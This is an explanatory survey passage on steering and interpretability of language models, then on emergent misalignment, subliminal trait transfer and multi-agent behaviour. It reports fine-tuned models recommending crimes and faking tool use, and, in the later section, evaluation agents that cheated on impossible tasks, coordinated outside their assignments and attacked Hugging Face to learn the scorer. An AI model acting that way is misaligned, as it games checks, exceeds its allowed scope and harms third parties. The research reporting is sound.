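People can write prompts for a model without knowing what is inside it, just as they can program the 6502 chip without knowing what is inside the chip. Wu and colleagues still see a reason to look for alternatives to prompting, because users can find wordings that bypass a prompt.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In the team's tests, sparse autoencoders had done worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites another 2025 evaluation, in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading properties. These results concern reading, so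 they don't show how well a carefully chosen feature can steer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. A feature may become active whenever a text mentions bridges without making the model write about bridges. The paper therefore gives each feature an input score, for how well the words linked to it match the texts that activate it, and an output score, for how well those words match what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. The tests covered only Gemma 2 models and one feature at a time.

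*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's verdict and claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the larger Gemma model, as measured by AxBench's own ratings. If these replies are right, the features were more useful than AxBench suggested, but researchers have to choose them by testing their effects, not just by looking at what activates them.

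### Between the best reader and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction for each job along a continuous range. Their formula for a direction is

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is a table of how the activations vary together among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers choose. For the film reviews, every entry of Σ is 2.25, and the formula gives the direction (1, −2.25/(2.25 + λ)). When λ is close to zero, this is almost (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length. When λ is 2.25, it is (1, −0.5), and when λ is very large, it is almost (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means.

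A strong push can look effective simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. The 60 cases are not independent, since they come from only three models and two concepts, but the pattern also held with matched texts for reading and steering. For sentiment, steering along a direction partway along the range had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than steering along the difference of means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared with the matched texts.

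They also transferred directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance reading performance. The transferred difference of means kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### An angle of 83 degrees

Galeone and colleagues studied two behaviours in the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The first was that the model, when asked for data in a format called JSON, always puts the data inside markers for computer code. The researchers took the model's output weights for an opening brace, which begins JSON without markers, and subtracted the weights for the marker. The resulting direction distinguished answers with markers from those without. Adding this direction in six late layers removed the markers from every answer, and the answers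 stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

The second behaviour was making things up. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, the model often names a city. But its activations differ between real and invented places and people, and a probe separated the two perfectly at every layer from the fifth on. Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from the output weights of opening words such as "Unfortunately", and a refusal direction from words such as "cannot".

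They compared the two directions using the cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Pushing the activations one unit along the detection direction therefore moves them only 0.12 units along the refusal direction. To move them one unit towards refusal this way, a researcher would have to push 8.3 units, and nearly all of that push would be at right angles to the refusal direction.

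The rest of the push can also matter, because later layers respond to it. A strong push along the detection direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things. Pushing along a second detector, built from the difference of means between invented and real cases, made the model refuse less often. This detector distinguished invented from real cases just as well, and was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.06).

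Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal increases movement along the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37 units per unit of push. With this rotated direction, the model refused 73% of questions about obviously invented things, up from 40% without steering, and 60% of those about plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13%. It wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. Galeone and colleagues did not compare the rotated direction with the original in this harder test, so the figures do not show how much the rotation itself contributed.

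Galeone and colleagues tried using the cosine between the reading and steering directions as a quick test of whether a behaviour can be steered, and they warn that it does not work. For format, they had used the same vector to read and to steer, so the cosine had to be 1. When they built a separate detector from the model's activations, it was almost at right angles to the direction that removed the markers, even though that direction steered perfectly. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are normally almost at right angles, with a cosine typically only about 0.02 away from zero.

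There is also no single detection direction to compare, because the two detectors for invented things both worked almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. A small Llama model had nearly the same geometry as Gemma, with a cosine of 0.20, and refused every question about invented things without any steering. The useful difference between the two behaviours was whether the steering direction also worked as a detector. The format direction did, almost perfectly, while the refusal direction was a mediocre detector of invented things. Researchers had to find a steering direction before they could check this, so the check could not replace the steering experiment.

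### Missed medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked whether steering could correct errors with serious consequences. They collected 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed urgent action, such as an allergic emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, identified 65 of the 144 hazards. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time.

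The researchers then tried four methods of using this information to improve the answers. One used Steerling, a model built to pass its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts. Each method could help a model recognise hazards it had missed, but could also make it miss hazards it had recognised before.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost | Same method with random changes |
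|---|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Patching activations in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Steering Qwen towards recognised hazards, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

In the first row, changing the hazard concepts corrected a fifth of the errors, but changing random concepts did no worse. The best setting switched the hazard concepts *off*, which makes it even less likely that the corrections came from drawing the model's attention to hazards.

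In the last row, the researchers pushed along the difference between the average activations for recognised and missed hazards. At a tenth of the strongest setting, this corrected five errors and created five, while a push in a random direction corrected seven and created seven. At half the strongest setting, it corrected ten more errors than it created, while a random push corrected three and created nine. The direction therefore probably has a specific effect when the push is strong enough. The totals leave out the harmless cases, where a push towards urgency could raise false alarms.

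Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They subtract 45.1%, the share of hazards Qwen recognised, from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. But AUROC measures only how well hazards are ranked above other cases, while the share recognised also depends on the threshold for flagging a hazard. A model could rank every case perfectly, for an AUROC of 100%, and still recommend urgent action for only the most obvious 45% of hazards. Lowering the threshold would then let it catch the rest.

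The share of recognised hazards also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Their program searched for certain phrases and missed many answers that recommended urgent action in other words. When scored with a better program, Qwen recognised 72.9% of the hazards without steering, about 40 more cases than under the original scoring. That increase is about half the size of the 79 errors that steering was supposed to correct.

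The probe also had the advantage of learning from physicians' labels, whereas the model received only instructions. It may have gained another advantage by detecting where each case came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that recognised only the source of each case would score about 83%.

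The result for sparse autoencoders is the weakest evidence of the four. Nobody had published one for this model, so the researchers trained their own on the 400 cases, a tiny amount of text. On average, 1,455 of its features were active at a time, too many to be called sparse, and the features may have been poor ones. Despite these weaknesses, the study gives a hospital no reason to expect steering to repair most of a model's errors, and its random controls are a good example for other such tests.

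### Bets, training and a grid world

Sometimes researchers try to steer a behaviour that the model may not have. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realisation effect, the tendency of losing gamblers to take more risks while a loss is only on paper and fewer once they have settled it. A direction in a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 distinguished settled outcomes from open ones in 91% of new pairs of descriptions, and in 81% of the pairs the researchers used to test the model's bets.

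Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along this direction while it chose bets of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. At every strength, the median change in the bet was zero. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs, even when they reversed the steering, which should have had the opposite effect. Without steering, the activations at first seemed related to the bets, but the relation almost vanished once the researchers accounted for differences between the kinds of prompt.

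The model may not use this signal for betting, but the null result has two other possible explanations. First, 25 models given a separate set of prompts had already failed to reproduce the human pattern, so there may have been no such effect to steer. Second, the push had little effect even on how the model described a situation. When the researchers asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, a strong push raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, so the experiment was not a good test of whether that description affects the model's bets.

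Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the same question during training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each saved at eight points. Probes could read the target property almost perfectly in every model from step 1,000 of 143,000. Pushing along the probes' directions had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the answers worse in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, but that effect was gone by the next saved step.

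Xun counted an effect as clear if it was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of random pushes. About two of the 48 combinations would pass that threshold by chance, so the five that did are weak evidence, although four harmful effects so close together are harder to attribute to chance. The main finding is that the other 43 combinations showed no clear effect, and Xun followed a plan fixed before collecting the data. The gap between reading and steering did not shrink in larger models, but the measurements there were less precise, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

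Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested a model with 20 billion weights that had to move around a grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before every move. The researchers could predict fairly well how strongly the model favored one of the four possible moves from its activations on the last 12 tokens of reasoning. The correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning.

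They then tried to make the model choose a particular move. A push along a direction associated with that move worked 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push. Copying all the activations for those 12 tokens from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time it had given its original move a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases.

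The readable signal showed how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. The experiment also showed that people could easily redirect the model through its text. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the move, not that the model ignored the information.

### What a failed edit rules out

A useful edit to a language model's activations has to work on new prompts and leave other behaviour alone. In one sense, an edit that corrects the answer to a single prompt always exists, because the model calculates its next token from the activations at any one layer, taken over the whole prompt. If a researcher replaces all of them with the activations from another prompt of the same length, the model will predict the same next token as it did for that other prompt. But a researcher who already has a prompt that gives the right answer has little need for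 this edit.

The evidence against such edits is narrower than titles about failed control suggest. Most of the studies are preprints on open models with at most 20 billion weights, and each tried only a few kinds of edit. An edit that fails at one layer may still work at a neighbouring one. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that a push along a probe's direction at one layer faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour, but the effect of pushing at a range of layers lasted to the output. Walsh and Barkett edited only one layer, as did Xun, who chose a simple edit so that the same test would apply to every model.

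A bad direction can also make steering look ineffective. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) guards against this by testing a direction trained to produce the desired effect alongside directions from a probe and a difference of means. If only the trained direction works, the problem is how the researchers chose the other two. If all three fail, steering along a single direction at that point in the model is probably too simple, although an edit elsewhere or further training might still work.

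Probe directions do steer some models. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images of street scenes. Adding a probe's weights to their activations could change what they reported about the chosen object while the rest of the description stayed accurate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success with a robot-control model. The researchers adjusted the probe's direction to account for how the model's last stage turns activations into movements, and the adjusted direction steered all seven quantities they tested. Such information about later stages was missing from the film-review example, where the effect of a push depended on whether later layers added or subtracted.

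*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) compares several ways of reading visual concepts in models that describe images. It finds that one method, Emb-Lens, reads these concepts well but is "remarkably poor at steering".

Whether a push changes a model's answer also depends on how close the model already was to changing it. A push that adds 2 to the score of an alternative answer will make that answer win if it was behind by 1, but not if it was behind by 5. Sadeghi and Becker saw something like this when they steered models towards answering "I don't know". The share of such answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These confident errors are also the ones that users would find hardest to spot.

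### Why a readable property may go unused

Training a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the probe learns its use of that information from its training, and the model's later layers need not use it the same way. The engineer with the two-variable system could also read a variable that she could not steer, but in her case no input reached the variable. Here, researchers can change the activations freely, but the change may have no effect on the later layers.

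A network can carry a property forward just because the property was in the prompt. Even a network that has learned almost nothing can pass on enough information about the prompt's words for a trained classifier to tell two kinds of prompt apart. This probably happened in Xun's larger models. After 1,000 training steps, their answers were barely better than chance, yet a probe could already read the property that should have determined those answers.

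In a fully trained model, other signals may outweigh the one for the property. When Gemma was asked about the capital of Norlandia, its activations near the end of the calculation mostly promoted "Nor", the first piece of the country's name. Galeone and colleagues found that the part of the activations along the detection direction was only about a twelfth as large as the rest, and removing that part hardly changed the prediction.

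That is better evidence than a failed push, because it tests whether the model's answer depends on what the probe reads. It still does not prove that the model never uses the distinction between real and invented places, because many directions carried that distinction and Galeone and colleagues removed only one. The small Llama model must have used the distinction somehow, since it refused the invented cases and answered the real ones, but they could not find how.

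A probe that is useless for steering a model may still help people catch its errors. Basu and colleagues suggest using theirs to flag cases the model may have got wrong, so that a person can review them. This use does not require the model's later layers to respond to the signal. But the probe would have to detect hazards in messages from new clinics and patients, and its score on the 400 cases it was developed with cannot show that it would.

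## Local checks that missed system-wide behaviour, 2025 to 2026

Editing one fact in a language model can unintentionally change other answers. Since 2025, researchers have found a much broader effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Other unexpected behaviour appears only when copies of a model exchange messages. A developer could inspect every training example, or test each copy alone, and still not know how the whole system would behave.

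### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws, which the answers didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other things. They called this emergent misalignment, using "misalignment" to mean malicious behaviour towards people, or encouraging them to do something illegal or unethical.

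*Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. At 4.7%, a developer who asked ten unrelated questions would have a 62% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

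Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that said the code was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it. Nadaf did not find this difference in a smaller Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version.

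Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones, and a reviewer would find them harder to spot. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for producing wrong answers without giving it any to copy.

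Anyone who knew the subject could have found the errors in these examples by reading them, but that would not have shown how far the effects would spread or how many errors it would take to cause them. Wrong answers had to make up 75% of the code examples to cause mild misalignment, but 25% was enough for health advice.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on ordinary human writing causes broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report broad misalignment after training on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Wang and colleagues tried several human-written datasets, good and bad, and found less than 1% misalignment in GPT-4o after excluding versions that had started to write nonsense.

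### Persona features

According to Nature Asia, the journal version of the original study did not explain how the behaviour spreads from one task to others. Wang and colleagues found part of the explanation using a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

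The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a consistent character that a model takes on. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

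Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters, such as a villain or a joker, give bad advice on every subject. Strengthening one of them makes thousands of wrong training answers more likely at once, but it also makes the rest of that character's behaviour more likely.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models, all of them open. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found stories about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that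 these features are only part of the explanation, and that fine-tuning also degrades how a model handles personas in general.

The toxic persona feature gave an early warning in two of Wang and colleagues' experiments. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating in programming tests also scored 0%, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it did not have.

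Repairing the misaligned model took little training. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

The researchers got these results without having to explain individual neurons. They found a higher-level quantity that they could measure, that varied with the behaviour across subjects, and that changed the behaviour when they adjusted it. Many other attempts at steering had failed, and this one probably succeeded in part because the researchers chose features by testing their effects.

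But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they had a set of questions that brought out the misalignment. When they repeated the first stage of the search using only the fine-tuning examples instead of those questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had to notice them in that list and guess what they meant.

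### Preventing the spread

A persona vector is a simpler tool for the same job. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can compute one automatically from a written description of a trait. The vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. Researchers can use it to monitor the trait or steer the model away from it. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), they can also use persona vectors to find the fine-tuning examples that will give a model a particular persona.

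Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. They steered the model *towards* the trait while it trained. Suppose a model fits bad medical answers best when its activation along the trait's direction is 3, and the activation starts at 0. If a researcher adds 3 throughout training, the weights don't need to change to raise the activation, and it returns to 0 when she stops. If she subtracts 2 instead, the weights have to change enough to add 5, and the activation is 5 when she stops.

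Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. The arithmetic above might explain this. They themselves suggest that the persona is only one part of a solution spread across the model, so removing it during training can be counterproductive.

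Some other interventions appear below. The two studies used different models and questions, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Intervention | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Nadaf | Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead | about 27% | about 27% |
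| Drake and Eberstadt | Removing a persona direction from a model that was already misaligned | 21% | 10% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour | 4.75% | 0.0% |

A drawback of the result in the top row is that the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Nadaf, working alone, tested one model, and three attempts to edit its weights after training did not remove the misalignment. A direction that controls the behaviour at one stage can therefore be useless, or even harmful, at another.

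The training method also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight model on the same insecure code in two ways. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Someone who knew the model and the data perfectly could not have predicted which rate would result without also knowing the training method.

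Researchers have made some progress in predicting how fine-tuning changes a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Nadaf found that the first training step predicted fairly well how far each question's answer would shift (a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). But most of this correlation arose because some questions were easier to shift than others, since ordinary conversation moved the answers in the same direction. These forecasts may help a developer choose which questions to test, but not decide whether a dataset is safe.

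### False facts that filters pass

A company that updates its model with new facts is unlikely to include malicious advice. But *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking falsehoods can also cause broad misalignment. The researchers first trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became after training. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% for mildly wrong answers to more than 60% for the most absurd ones.

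They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events for which the model clearly favoured the true outcome. They made two sets of false training examples for each event. For one set, they told a model to state the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

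For 11 of the 12 events, the set based on a coherent world caused less misalignment. The researchers think this is because that set led the model to represent the new fact as true, whereas the other set trained it to assert something it still represented as false.

None of the checks tried on the data identified which set was more dangerous. A safety filter called Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful advice. Persona vectors gave higher scores for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulation to the false facts than to true versions of the same facts. But the scores were similar for both sets, so they detected the falsehood without predicting how much harm it would do.

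One internal measurement did track the harm. Models that still represented the true fact more strongly after training were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across the events for the more harmful set. But developers can take this measurement only after training, when they can also test for misalignment by asking the model unrelated questions. The measurement would be most useful for detecting behaviour that such questions do not bring out.

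### Traits passed on through numbers

Inspecting examples is even less useful when they contain no errors at all. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
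2. A filter deletes any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

According to Nature Asia's press release on the 2026 journal version, student models also became harmful after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

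A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on the sum of the two weights, and its preference for cats equals the first weight. The teacher has weights of 2 and 0, and the student starts with 0 and 0. To write the same numbers as the teacher, the student needs weights that sum to 2, and the smallest change that does this makes them 1 and 1. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats. If the student were built differently, so that its preference for cats equalled the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

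The filter in the cat experiment worked as intended, but it checked only the data. A reader would find no reference to cats in the numbers, and the numbers' effect depends on the model trained on them. A check of both the data and the student model could in principle detect that effect.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises another possibility, that the filter passes on information about the teacher. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and distillation means training one model on another's output. In three experiments, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the unsafe teacher's output, but almost none from normal teachers. The unsafe teacher's remaining examples came from only 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts. Even if every remaining example was harmless, the pattern of missing ones could reveal something about the teacher.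 This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models passed on the behaviour even when the filter kept most of the data.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile, at least in open models. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and it depended on the system prompt, a short instruction placed before every conversation. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13.0%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model under its usual prompt.

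This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but it also makes the trait easier to miss. A developer who tested the wolf-loving student without its usual prompt would have found almost no sign of the trait, so even a test of the whole model can miss a trait if it is run under the wrong conditions.

Looking inside the model may help to detect or suppress hidden traits. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, steered a teacher model to create subliminal data, then calculated how training on that data would change a model. The changes correlated with the direction they had used to steer the teacher, which suggests a way to audit data for a trait someone already suspects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a training method that limits movement along such a direction. The method suppressed the hidden trait while the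 model still learned its task.

Developers usually don't know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the weight changes produced by several datasets from the same teacher. The datasets cover different tasks but carry the same hidden trait, so the part their weight changes share should represent that trait. Amplifying this part makes the trait obvious, and removing it suppresses the trait. This recovered the animal preferences without labels. The method needs more than one dataset, and nobody has shown that it works as well for complicated traits such as a tendency to deceive.

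### Two copies of Claude

Unexpected behaviour can develop without any change to a model's weights. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report published with the models, Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system tends to approach from many starting points.

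The researcher who set up the conversations said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, and finally to something like spiritual bliss. The system card, in a passage reprinted by Nautilus, describes the pattern as remarkably strong and unexpected, and states that Anthropic had not intentionally trained for it. According to a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, the state also developed within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

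A slight tendency in each reply could be enough to turn a long conversation spiritual. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how spiritual the conversation is, and each reply keeps 90% of the previous value and adds 0.1. A single reply to an ordinary message, starting from 0, scores only 0.1, which a tester would hardly notice. After 30 replies the score is about 0.96, and it would be nearly the same if the conversation had started at 0.5. Differences in the starting point shrink with each reply, whereas in a chaotic system they would grow, so it is easier to predict where the conversation ends up than how it gets there.

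Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests an explanation of this kind, comparing the conversations to repeatedly asking an image model to copy its own picture, which can end in a caricature. Nobody has confirmed the explanation by measuring the change from one reply to the next.

If the explanation is right, researchers could have predicted the end state from single replies, provided they knew which small tendency to measure. Running the conversation is much easier. But the result for one model is weak evidence about its successors. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests of seven Claude models, each in 200 conversations of 30 turns. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its own behaviour was a performance, and Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself.

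The models could avoid the spiritual phase at the end of their conversations without anyone needing to explain why it occurred. When allowed to end a conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching that phase. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated from the others, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when they did. METR, which tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

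Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One of them started a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined it and exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

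The agents acted alike partly because they coordinated. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

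The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. Much of their joint work aimed to get round that check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

METR's account has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, but a small share of the activity was missing. They had too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The figures are therefore approximate, although the cooperation is well documented.

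Testing agents one at a time would probably not have shown that one of them would start the board. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set one up. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have a 99% chance of seeing none do so, but among 20,000 agents running together, the chance that at least one would is 86%. Once a board exists, agents that would never have started one can still join it. Agents may be more likely to set up a board than this example assumes, since they had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

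Studying a single model more closely could have revealed some of the behaviours that contributed to the attack. A developer could give one agent an impossible task to see whether it cheats, then show it a fake message board to see whether it accepts orders from strangers. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and a test of one agent might have exposed this willingness. But someone would first have had to think of including a message board in the test. Such a test also could not show how 1,200 agents would divide the work. Unlike the gates on a chip, the agents had no set limits on what they could ask of one another.

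Running all the agents together revealed what they would do, but that run was the incident itself. A smaller group on a sealed network would be safer to study, though it might not behave like a larger one, just as Braess's link did no harm when traffic was light. METR's investigation doesn't show how many agents it takes for a coordinator to appear, so if none appeared in a test with 50 agents, that would be weak evidence that none would appear among 1,200.

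## How developers control models they only partly understand, 2025 to 2026

The models that companies sell can go wrong in all of these ways, but they mostly do what their users ask. Developers achieve this more by testing and correcting behaviour than by explaining it. They train a model, test how it behaves as a whole, retrain it or add filters where it misbehaves, release it, watch how people use it, and start again. Some tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In others, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour over a long conversation.

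This is feedback control, so the developer can respond to an error without identifying its cause, as a thermostat does. For example, OpenAI researchers repaired the misaligned GPT-4o by retraining it, without using the persona features they had found. The developer also doesn't need to forecast far ahead, just as the operator of a chaotic map doesn't. Some safety research goes further and assumes that models will always be partly opaque.

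### What the feedback depends on

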